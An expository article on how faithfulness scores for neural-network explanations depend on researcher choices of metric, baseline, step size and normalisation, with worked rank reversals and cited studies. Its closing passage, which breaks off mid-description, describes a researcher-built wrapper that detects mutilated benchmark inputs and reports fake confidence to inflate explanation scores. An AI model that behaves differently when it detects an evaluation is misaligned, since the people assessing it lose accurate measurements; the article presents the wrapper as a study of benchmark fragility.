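# Metric selection as a researcher degree of freedom in interpretability papers

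## What a faithfulness score is and which choices lie behind it

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network gives a particular output. The network computes that output from a very large number of numerical weights, and people cannot tell the reason for it by reading the weights. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and an output and return an account of what produced the output. The many existing methods often give different accounts of the same output, so papers usually support an explanation with a number called a faithfulness score. Metric selection is the choice of how to compute that number. Several ways of computing it are normally acceptable, and they do not always favour the same explanation.

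### An image classifier and its heat map

A small network that recognises handwritten digits takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels and outputs a score for each digit from 0 to 9. When it classifies an image as a seven, an explanation method can give each of the 784 pixels a number for its importance to that answer. Saliency, one of the oldest methods, measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. KernelSHAP hides many different combinations of pixels and estimates each pixel's contribution from the results. All three produce a feature attribution, a list of importance numbers that authors typically print as a heat map over the image.

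A heat map can look convincing and still be wrong about the network. People recognise a seven by its horizontal bar, so a map that highlights the bar will satisfy most readers, even if the network relied on the empty area at the lower left. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a given input. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of language models, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how good the explanation looks to a person. The difference matters in practice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to decide whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. It also cites United States law, which requires a lender who refuses credit to state the principal reasons.

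Faithfulness is usually tested indirectly. If the highlighted pixels mattered, destroying them should lower the network's confidence in "seven", while destroying unimportant pixels should change it little. The researcher therefore damages the input in the order given by the heat map and records how the output changes. A faithfulness metric is a formula that turns those changes into a score.

Researchers have to test explanations indirectly because they lack ground truth, the known correct explanation. A researcher who doubts a digit classifier's accuracy figure can check its predictions against human labels, but there are no such labels for the classifier's reasons. If the damaged images look so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapses whichever pixels are removed first, the score would partly measure the network's reaction to unfamiliar images. It might then rank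 the worse heat map higher. Researchers couldn't detect this from the results, because they would need the correct explanation for comparison.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compares the three methods above on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, using a small LeNet-type network. Going through its evaluation step by step shows how often a researcher has to make a choice.

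The first choice behind a faithfulness score is the metric. Shanklin and colleagues chose the removal curve, which tracks the network's output as the most important pixels are removed. They could instead have kept only the important pixels and checked whether the answer stayed the same, or tested whether the importance numbers predict the size of each change in the output. These metrics test different claims, and they argue that an attribution does not itself determine which claim it makes. A reader can take it as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out one decisive set of features. Requiring an attribution to be accurate does not settle which of these readings is meant, so they deny that picking a metric is a neutral decision about measurement.

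The next choice is whether to normalise the importance values before comparing them, since different methods produce values on very different scales. Some researchers standardise them, but Wickstrøm and colleagues did not in their starting setup.

Then the author sorts the pixels from most to least important and divides the list into equal groups, one for each step. The starting setup removed 28 pixels at a time, which makes 28 steps for a whole digit. The list of common choices also included groups of 14 and 56. Large groups give a coarse curve, but small groups take more computing time, and removing only one or a few pixels at a time can change a network's output in ways that have little to do with the content of the image.

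The network takes 784 numbers as input, so a removed pixel still needs a value, called the baseline. The starting setup used uniform noise; common alternatives are Gaussian noise, blurring and zeros. Zero is a poor choice for MNIST, though people use it on photographs. The background of a digit is already black, so setting those pixels to zero may change nothing.

The network now classifies each of the 28 progressively damaged images, and the outputs form a curve. Researchers must also decide when to stop damaging the image. Wickstrøm and colleagues followed standard practice and continued until the whole image was gone, but they mention the option of stopping once the prediction changes. Aggregation then reduces the curve to one number. They used the area under the curve, where a low value means an early, steep drop and hence a better explanation; other papers correlate the outputs with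 the importance numbers. Finally, researchers decide how many images to average over. The study used 1,000 for MNIST, 500 for a medical dataset whose test set has fewer than 1,000 images, and only 100 for ImageNet, whose larger photographs take more computation to process.

With uniform noise as the baseline, Saliency scored best at 20.23, ahead of KernelSHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. With blurring instead, LRP moved from last place to first at 19.31, ahead of Saliency at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87. This is a rank reversal, meaning that two settings of the evaluation rank the same methods in different orders. Both baselines are in common use, and a paper could have reported either table alone without breaking any rule.

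Wickstrøm and colleagues write any such evaluation as a function that returns a score s, F(f, x, e, a, b, c) = s. The model f, the input x and the explanation e are under study, while a, b and c are settings the researcher must choose. By their count, faithfulness metrics have at least three such settings, whereas metrics that check whether a heat map falls inside a marked region of the image usually have one or none.

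A variant is one complete set of choices for the settings. Three group sizes, three baselines and the choice of whether to normalise give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 variants, and allowing both kinds of aggregation would double that to 36. The defensible set consists of the variants that a competent reviewer would accept. This criterion comes from other fields. In *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers across several disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) call an analysis defensible if it could pass peer review as the only analysis in the paper. They add that the test applies to the whole combination, because two options that are each reasonable can be unreasonable together. Running and reporting the entire defensible set is called multiverse analysis. In preregistration, researchers instead record their hypotheses and analysis choices, with a date, before they see results.

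### A circuit in a language model

Attributions identify which parts of the input matter to a model's output. Much recent work instead looks inside the model for a circuit, a subset of its components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. In the most studied example, the language model GPT-2 has to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a small part of the network performs this task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines their test in detail.

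The logic is similar to that of the digit test but usually reversed, in that the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. Ablating the other components means replacing their activations (the numbers they pass on) to delete the information they carry. If the circuit does the task, the model should still score "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues measured the share of this gap that remains after ablation. In an invented example, if "Mary" scored 4 points above "John" in the intact model and 3 points above in the ablated model, the circuit would have recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

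Miller and colleagues count six decisions inside the ablation:

- how finely to divide the model into parts;
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection or path;
- which value to put in its place;
- whether to do so at every word position or only at some;
- whether to damage a normal run or to repair a run on an altered prompt;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

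A faithfulness score depends on the output metric and six other methodological choices. In a side-by-side comparison of seven earlier studies, each study differed from all the others in at least one of those six. Methods can also be mismatched within a single paper. In the "John and Mary" case, Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components.

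Papers also use the word "faithfulness" for different metrics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as a normalised share of the model's performance, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it as a distance between the output probabilities of the model and those of the circuit. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 in the first paper and 0 in the second.

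Researchers can partly work around the missing ground truth for circuits by building or training small models whose mechanism they know in advance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) names Tracr, InterpBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as environments that make exact recovery easier to test. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench models. They swapped some parts of each known circuit for others to make alternative circuits of the same size, then tested whether the faithfulness score could be used to identify which circuit better reproduced the model's answers on unseen prompts.

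In one of the ten models, ablating with zeros gave the worse circuit the higher score in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and a rival. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers an average of 61 percentage points less often than the other. Ablating with average activations produced no such errors in the same model. The test of how often a circuit matches the model's answers also relies on ablation, so it is imperfect. But the known circuits matched at least 97 per cent of the models' answers on this test, and a 61-point gap is hard to attribute to its flaws. A researcher who used zeros to study an ordinary trained model would have had no known circuit to check the score against.

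### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used it for the decisions that come up while collecting and analysing data: whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, which measures to combine. Their plainest example comes from roughly 30 articles on reaction times in one journal, where researchers discarded responses as "too fast" if they fell in the fastest 2.5 per cent, or more than two standard deviations from the mean, or below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so an author can justify whichever one helps. The choice between noise, blur and zeros is closely similar. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint on one model and one task, has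 since applied the idea to circuits, with seven analytic choices whose options all come from published implementations.

Simmons and colleagues attributed the behaviour to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they had not thought the doubtful findings of the time were fraudulent. They had guessed that researchers ran many analyses and reported the ones that worked, a habit the three later called "p-hacking".

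Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, thought even this description too narrow. Researchers who run only one analysis conclude that criticism of "p-hacking" doesn't apply to them, but their choice of analysis may still have depended on the data. The analyses they would have run on different data also count, even though they never ran them. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would have left it alone in a sample without the skew.

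Gelman and Loken write T(y; φ) for the result of a test on data y under analysis choices φ. Preregistration fixes φ in advance. A researcher on a forking path runs a single test whose settings depend on the data, T(y; φ(y)). A researcher who is "fishing" runs many tests and reports the best result, T(y; φ_best(y)).

Carried over to faithfulness scores, and with intent taken into account, this gives three cases worth keeping apart:

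- **Deliberate manipulation.** An author searches the defensible set for the variant that makes a favoured method win, knowing that the result misleads. Wickstrøm and colleagues wrote this search down as an optimisation problem to show that it can succeed, which is a different matter from showing that anyone does it.
- **Trying several variants and keeping the best.** The arithmetic is the same as in manipulation, and only the state of mind differs. An author may sincerely think that the baseline which separates the methods most clearly is the least noisy one. Gelman and Loken discuss just this reasoning in psychology: the premise may even be correct, and the mistake is to draw conclusions from that measure alone.
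- **Making one choice that would have differed had the data differed.** Imagine an author whose new method produces heat maps with broad, connected patches. Removing pixels in large groups seems to suit such maps, so the author picks large groups and runs the evaluation once. Had the maps come out as scattered dots, small groups would have seemed just as natural.

Only manipulation requires bad faith. A choice can also depend on the data without being a harmful forking path. For example, rejecting zero as the baseline value for MNIST because the digits have black backgrounds depends on the dataset, but the reason would hold whichever method scored best. The choice becomes harmful when the explanations or their scores influence which test is used to evaluate them.

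A reader of the finished paper cannot tell the cases apart, because each produces a table with one baseline, one group size and a winner. Repeating the study will not distinguish them either. In psychology, a false positive may disappear when a study is repeated with new participants, but the same model, images and settings will produce practically the same scores every time.

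## Choosing the metric

An author who wants to report a faithfulness score can choose from many formulas. VXAI, a 2025 review from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), sorts the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups. Some groups concern properties other than faithfulness, such as whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, but a single group can contain several formulas. For example, VXAI puts infidelity, Sensitivity-n and two metrics called "faithfulness" in the same group because they all compare an explanation with the model's response to altered inputs.

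### Eight common metrics and the claims they test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness metrics in one notation and grouped them by the claim each one tests about the model. In the table below, x is the input and s(x) is the model's score, usually a probability, for the class it predicted for x. The letter w stands for an attribution and R for a rationale, which is an unweighted set of important features, such as a few words of a film review. Authors often form a rationale from the k highest-ranked features of an attribution.

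| Claim | Metric | Formula | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The numbers predict how the score changes | Infidelity | mean of (w·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random perturbations I | low |
| | Faithfulness correlation | correlation between s(x) − s(x without S) and the sum of w over S, for random sets S of n features | high |
| The score depends on the highlighted features | Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | high |
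| | Deletion curve | mean over k of s(x without the top k) | low |
| | PGI | mean absolute change in s after noise on the top k, averaged over k | high |
| The highlighted features are enough, or the others don't matter | Sufficiency | s(x) − s(x with only R) | low |
| | Insertion curve | mean over k of s(x with only the top k) | high |
| | PGU | mean absolute change in s after noise on all but the top k, averaged over k | low |

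Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare the summed importance of deleted words with the resulting drop in the model's score. Suppose an attribution gives two words 0.3 and 0.2. Under infidelity, the expected drop from deleting both is 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.1, the squared error is 0.16, and the metric averages such errors over many perturbations. Faithfulness correlation only requires larger sums to go with larger drops. Multiplying every number in a good attribution by ten would therefore make its infidelity much worse but leave its correlation unchanged.

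Comprehensiveness removes the whole rationale at once and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. The deletion curve from the digit example needs no cut-off between important and unimportant features. Some papers report the area over this curve (AOPC) instead of the area under it, so that higher is better. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds random noise to the top features and counts a change in either direction. The direction matters when a highlighted word is evidence against the predicted class. If deleting the word raises that class's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, comprehensiveness is −0.2, a bad result, whereas a change of the same size under PGI counts in the explanation's favour.

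Sufficiency reverses comprehensiveness by keeping only the rationale and measuring how much the score drops. The insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in order of importance, so a good ordering recovers the score early. PGU ("prediction gap on unimportant features") adds noise to everything outside the top features, which should barely change the output.

Six of the eight metrics came in pairs. DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness together with sufficiency, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed insertion together with deletion, and Agarwal and colleagues use PGU as the complement of PGI. An author who reports only one metric from a pair therefore omits a test that the designers meant to accompany it.

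### A rank reversal with three inputs

The two halves of a pair can favour opposite explanations. Take a model with three inputs and this score:

s = 0.8·max(a, b) + 0.1·c

It could be a crude spam filter. Here a and b stand for two suspicious words, either of which is enough to trigger the filter, and c is a weak extra hint. A message contains all three, so every input is 1 and the score is 0.9. Removing a word sets its input to 0. One explanation names {a} as the reason for the score and another names {c}.

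| Rationale | Score with only R | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score without R | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

{a} scores much better than {c} on sufficiency, because the word a alone nearly restores the full score. But {c} scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting a has no effect while b is still in the message. Measurement error can't explain the reversal, since the arithmetic is exact and the model is fully known.

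The rationale {a, b} would have scored well on both metrics, with a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8. The conflict arises because each explanation may name only one feature. Evaluations that fix k impose this kind of limit, and redundant evidence is common in real inputs. For instance, a negative film review usually contains more than one negative word.

Two metrics from the same group can also conflict. Removing the words in the order a, b, c gives scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 after each removal, with a mean of 0.33. The order c, a, b gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.53. A lower mean is better for a deletion curve, so the attribution that ranks the words a, b, c wins, although {c} won on comprehensiveness.

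Shanklin and colleagues prove a three-way version with four inputs and three attributions. One attribution is best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their proof, so the result does not depend on a model that behaves strangely.

### How far metrics conflict on trained networks

Reversals occur in constructed examples, and several groups have looked for them in trained networks. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and computed heat maps with four attribution methods. As a control they added an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the network. They then drew deletion curves over all 10,000 test images, removing either the most or the least relevant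 pixels first. If the least relevant pixels are removed first, the score should fall slowly for a good map.

The two orders gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, the best method was either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP) did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. The averages had very narrow confidence intervals, so more test images would have been unlikely to remove the conflict.

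*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces a much larger comparison, the LATEC benchmark, which covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, eleven of them for faithfulness. It uses photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations in total. In the image results, LRP Attention, a method for transformer networks, ranks first of 17 under pixel flipping, a deletion metric, and sixteenth under faithfulness correlation. A paper proposing this method could have presented it as the best available or nearly the worst, depending on which of these two metrics it reported.

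Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics for the same property agree on a method's rank, by checking whether the ranks were spread significantly less than random ranking would produce. On images, they usually were for KernelSHAP and two related methods, but for four others, including simple occlusion, they were in only about 27 per cent of cases. The metrics may still have agreed in some of the other cases, because a test on three to eleven metrics can easily miss real agreement. The 27 per cent figure also pools faithfulness with stability and complexity. Metrics can also agree that a method performs badly. KernelSHAP's ranks on images are consistent partly because nearly all the faithfulness metrics place it near the bottom.

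Researchers have found similar conflicts outside images. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compares metrics for classifiers of tabular data and concludes that their disagreement leaves users unsure which explanation is most faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to language models' written explanations. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the two metrics gave different results for 36 to 54 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 131 of about 310 explanations passed only one metric and 37 passed only the other, so switching metrics would change the share rated "faithful" by about 30 percentage points.

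Some metrics for other properties do agree closely. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran 14 metrics on nine explanation methods and three dummy methods. They tested three settings, two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a third on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Two metrics for the complexity of a heat map ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 1.0. Among the six faithfulness metrics, no pair had a statistically significant correlation in all three settings. The faithfulness metrics are therefore far from interchangeable, but they may still be related, because with only about a dozen methods to rank and a correction for multiple testing, a moderate correlation would not have counted as significant.

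The dummy methods are the more damaging part of the study because they test a metric without ground truth. The three dummies were a map of random numbers, an edge filter, and a smooth blob in the centre of every image. None of them uses the network, so a sound faithfulness metric should rank all three at the bottom. Stassin and colleagues found no faithfulness metric that did this consistently. Two deletion metrics ranked the random map well with one network architecture. A metric that tests whether the score rises steadily as important features return ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on another. The edge detector's success in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment was the same kind of failure.

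Rankings are even less stable when researchers look at one image at a time, as a person would when using a heat map to understand a particular decision. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which was ranked more consistently than the real methods, the highest value fell to 0.37.

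Their correlations between metrics are harder to interpret. For SHAP maps, the scores from the two removal orders correlated at 0.77 across images. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other, and the paper mentions no change of sign. If the sign was not changed, SHAP tended to do best in one order on the same images where it did worst in the other. A likely cause is that some images lose their classification whichever pixels are removed first, in which case both scores partly measure how fragile the image is.

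### Metrics that resemble the methods they judge

A metric can also favour a method because the two perform nearly the same calculation. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and uses the drop in the score as that feature's importance. For features a, b and c of the spam filter, it gives (0, 0, 0.1). Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be removed. They give (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), splitting the 0.8 equally between a and b.

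If we score both attributions with faithfulness correlation, removing one feature at a time, occlusion gets a perfect +1 and the Shapley values get −1. If we remove two at a time, the scores swap. With only three features, the correlation can only take extreme values here, so real results would be less extreme. But occlusion wins the one-at-a-time test by construction, because the metric repeats the measurements that occlusion uses as its scores. An author who proposed an occlusion method and evaluated it this way would be checking the method against itself.

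Shanklin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for B-Shap, a Shapley method that researchers at a bank proposed for explaining refusals of credit. Suppose there are m features, and a correlation metric removes each set D with a probability proportional to

1 / [C(m, |D|) · |D| · (m − |D|)]

where |D| is the number of features in the set and C(m, |D|) is the number of sets of that size. For explanations that name a fixed number of features, the metric then ranks them exactly by their average B-Shap contribution. B-Shap's own selection always comes first, or ties for first. The weighting is a respectable one that follows from the theory of Shapley values, so nothing about the metric would look suspicious to a reviewer.

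In experiments the resemblance is usually looser. Stassin and colleagues note that gradient-based methods produce sparse maps of scattered pixels, which tend to score better than other maps on the metrics tested. They suggest using those metrics only to compare methods whose maps look alike. Klein and colleagues report a similar problem with complexity metrics, which treat every pixel as independent. These metrics therefore rate a few isolated pixels as simpler than a single compact region, although most people would find the region easier to understand.

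Relying on a narrow set of metrics is risky. Klein and colleagues write that studies typically use one or two metrics per property, which invites selection bias and fits the conclusions to one perspective on faithfulness. They add that averaging over a few metrics makes the bias worse. The 18 earlier studies they compared gave contradictory assessments of Grad-CAM, a popular method, depending on the setup. Expected Gradients, which did best overall in their LATEC benchmark, did not appear in any of the 18.

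LATEC's remedy is to run all 20 metrics, rank the methods under each, and report the average rank with its spread. This is harder to manipulate than a single score, but the result still depends on which metrics are included. Five of LATEC's eleven faithfulness metrics remove important parts of the input and track the falling score: pixel flipping, region perturbation, deletion, and two variants called IROF and ROAD. Only one is an insertion curve. An average over the eleven therefore gives deletion tests five times the weight of insertion, and it would rank the methods differently if the benchmark had included more insertion metrics.

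### Noisy instruments or different claims

An average of this kind makes most sense if every metric is a noisy measure of a single quantity, faithfulness. Conflicting rankings would then be errors that better metrics would remove. Shanklin and colleagues reject this view for the metrics they study. They argue that the requirement to be faithful is incomplete, and that each metric completes it differently and so tests a different claim.

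Their argument relies on a common form for all eight metrics, which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs on which the researcher runs the model.
- **Assessment:** a rule that takes the model's score on the original and on one altered input, and returns how favourable the result is to the explanation.
- **Aggregation:** a way of combining the assessments into one number, usually the mean.

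The faithfulness of an explanation e is A[ℓ(ω; s)], where ω is a comparison drawn from a distribution ν, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation. For infidelity, the comparisons are random perturbations, the assessment is minus the squared forecasting error, and the aggregation is the mean. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, the input without the rationale, and its assessment is the drop in the score. The AOPC form of the deletion curve has the same assessment and aggregation but makes a comparison at every step.

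The form has rules that keep its parts separate. The researcher may not use further model outputs to choose the comparisons, the assessment may depend on the model only through the two scores, and a better assessment must never lower the total. A translation is correct only if it ranks every pair of explanations as the original formula does, and the translations of all eight metrics meet this condition.

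Shanklin and colleagues then distinguish three possible sources of conflict. Researchers might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but fill in its open details differently, or they might agree on every detail but measure the result imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the translations point to the second source. All eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they differ in which claim they test, on which inputs, and how strictly.

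The eight metrics share a standard partly because the framework admits no others. A researcher may believe that a faithful explanation must trace the network's internal computation, but a metric based on that idea would break the rule about using only the two scores. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for a fixed model, and they exclude metrics that intervene on the model itself, so their argument doesn't cover the evaluation of circuits.

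The case against treating metrics as noisy instruments also has a gap. They reason that because each translation reproduces its metric exactly, the metrics must define different quantities rather than measure one quantity with different errors. But a metric can be exactly defined and still be an imperfect indicator of something else. A bathroom scale's reading is an exact function of how far a spring is compressed, and people still use it to learn their weight. Comprehensiveness could be an indicator of this kind. Their separate argument, that an attribution doesn't by itself determine which claim is being made, is stronger because it doesn't depend on the translations. The spam filter example supports it, because "a alone is enough" and "the score depends on a" are different claims and only one of them is true.

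If metrics conflict because they test different claims, metrics that test the same claim should agree better than metrics that test different ones. The comparison of 14 metrics is a rough test of this prediction and gives it some support. In each of the two pairs of faithfulness metrics that Stassin and colleagues single out as significantly correlated, both metrics test the same claim. The metrics in one pair both correlate importance numbers with drops in the score, and their results had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks. The metrics in the other pair both delete important pixels or patches, and their results had a correlation of 0.79 on CIFAR-10. However, neither pair was significantly correlated in all three settings.

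LATEC contains a clear counterexample. On images, LRP Attention ranks first under pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD but sixteenth under IROF, although all four metrics test whether the output depends on the highlighted parts. Treating this gap as another open detail, on the grounds that the metrics make different comparisons, could leave the argument empty, because no result could ever support the noisy-instrument view if every difference in procedure counted as a different claim. Shanklin and colleagues recognize this difficulty and allow that the value that replaces a removed feature may belong on either side, depending on the setting and the method.

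The reversal on CIFAR-10 probably had both causes. Tomsett and colleagues noticed a measurement defect: replacing pixels with the average colour hardly damages an edge, because the edge remains visible at a lower contrast. They also noticed that SHAP gives some pixels negative relevance, so "least relevant first" removed the most negative pixels before the ones near zero. Better measurement would not settle whether a strongly negative pixel is the least relevant or among the most relevant, because that depends on what the attribution means.

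### What a single reported metric supports

The two explanations of the conflict have different consequences for an author who reports one metric. If metrics are noisy instruments, the author has taken one unreliable reading, and the uncertainty of the result has to include both the spread between metrics and the spread between images. Tomsett and colleagues found the spread between images to be large, and earlier papers had ignored it by reporting only averages. More metrics would help, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to attribution methods, recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting where they conflict. But the guide overstates its evidence when it cites Tomsett and colleagues for the claim that the top method under one metric is often the bottom method under another. They tested four methods and an edge detector on one network, and wrote that their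 results illustrate what can happen and do not hold for such metrics in general.

If each metric tests a different claim, one metric can be enough, provided that the author concludes no more than it tests. In the spam example, an author who reports the sufficiency of {a} can write that this word alone brings the score to 0.8 out of 0.9, but not that the filter relies on the word, since deleting it changes nothing. Averaging sufficiency with comprehensiveness would not establish either claim. A spammer could not use the average to find which words to delete to get past the filter, nor could someone who wants to catch more spam with a shorter list use it to find which words are enough.

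This second view also gives a biased author a good excuse. If several claims are legitimate, the author can find out which metric the new method wins, then write the matching claim into the introduction, and the finished paper will be consistent. Shanklin and colleagues instead want the justification to come from the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose it serves. Those grounds exist when a lender has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. A paper that introduces a general-purpose attribution method and tests it on ImageNet usually isn't written for a particular recipient or purpose, so its author can choose any claim in the table.

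## Choosing the baseline, the step size and the normalisation

After choosing a metric, an author still has to choose its settings. The deletion curve is the clearest example, because it has few settings and several groups have varied them while keeping everything else fixed.

As in the digit example, the researcher replaces the input's features group by group, starting with the most important, and a small area under the curve of outputs counts as a good result. The researcher chooses the baseline, the group size, whether to normalise the attributions, and how to summarise the curve.

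### What the baseline compares a feature with

Take a model with two inputs and the score s = 2x₁ + x₂. At the point (1, 3) the score is 5. Replacing one input at a time gives different drops under two baselines:

| Baseline | Score without x₁ | Drop | Score without x₂ | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2.5) | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With a baseline of zero for both inputs, x₂ is more important than x₁. Changing the baseline for x₂ to 2.5 makes x₁ more important. The baseline also changes which explanation does better on the deletion curve, where a lower mean score is better. With the zero baseline, an explanation that ranks x₂ first has a mean score of 1 over the two deletion steps, and one that ranks x₁ first has 1.5. With the other baseline, the means are 3.5 and 2.75, so the explanation that ranks x₁ first does better.

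Both rows are correct, because they compare x₂ with different baselines. If x₂ counts a borrower's late payments, zero is the natural baseline. If x₂ is a blood value that is about 2.5 in healthy people, zero is a poor baseline because no living patient could have that value.

Pixels seldom have such an obvious reference value. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists what existing methods do instead: some set the pixel to zero, some set it to a default such as grey, some fill it in from neighbouring pixels, and some sample a replacement from a distribution. There is no special reason to treat zero as "absent", and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) points out that replacing features with zeros implicitly defines a baseline.

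Zero is a poor baseline for the black backgrounds of MNIST, and it can reward the wrong heat map. Suppose a network tells a 3 from an 8 by the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have ink. A faithful heat map would highlight that space, but setting black pixels to zero doesn't change them, so the curve stays flat and the map scores poorly. A map that highlights only the ink scores well. This favours multiplying the gradient by the input, which always gives black pixels an importance of zero and so never wastes a step on the background.

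Other baseline values have the opposite fault of adding information to the input. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of covering part of a photograph with green, which may supply evidence for the class "grass". The change in the output then reflects both the loss of the covered content and the effect of the green.

### Group size, normalisation and the summary number

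Group size matters because a coarse curve ignores the order inside each group. An invented model with four inputs, all equal to 1, is enough to reverse a ranking:

s = 0.5·max(a, b) + 0.4·c + 0.1·d

One explanation ranks the inputs c, a, d, b and another ranks them a, b, d, c. If we remove one input at a time by setting it to zero, the first gives scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.425. The second gives 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.475, so the first wins because a lower mean is better. If we remove two at a time, the means are 0.30 and 0.25, and the second wins. Removing a has no effect while b is still there, and removing both together leaves the resulting score of 1.0 out of the second explanation's mean.

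Subtracting the mean from an image's attributions and dividing by their standard deviation doesn't change a deletion curve, because the curve depends only on the order of the attributions. It doesn't change a correlation over equal-sized groups of pixels either. Normalisation does affect metrics that depend on the size of the attributions, such as infidelity. It also matters when an author takes absolute values as well, since a strongly negative pixel then moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

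Scoring a curve by area favours an early collapse in the model's output, while scoring it by correlation favours a steady decline. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe the correlation as a comparison between the model's outputs and the total attribution of each group, reasoning that the output should decline gradually as important parts disappear. Suppose two explanations both assign 3, 2 and 1 to their three groups, and the outputs fall to 0.3, 0 and 0 for the first explanation and to 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for the second. The first scores better on area because its mean output is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the second, but the second scores better on correlation, with 1 compared with 0.87.

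### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Whatever the baseline, removing much of an image produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the images the network was trained on. Halfway along the curve, half of a photograph may be noise, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Using the same test for two methods doesn't cancel the problem, because removing the scattered pixels picked out by one map distorts the image differently from removing the compact patches picked out by another.

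*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to a comparison of six attribution methods to separate this effect from the loss of important pixels. It concluded that the strangeness of isolated pixels and the information they carry both lower the output.

Stopping the test early would avoid the most heavily altered images, but the researcher would then have to choose a stopping point. In the tests reported in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. A researcher who stopped early would therefore rate that method higher than one who continued to the end.

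Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far unusual inputs can distort a score. They worked with classifiers of text, such as film reviews, and with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both metrics run the classifier on mutilated texts, either the highlighted tenth of the words alone or the other nine tenths. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, a detector, to recognise which kind of text it was looking at. They then wrapped the classifier in a simple rule:

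- If the text is an ordinary review, return the classifier's own answer.
- If it contains only highlighted words, report complete confidence in the predicted label.
- If the highlighted words are missing, report no confidence in that label.

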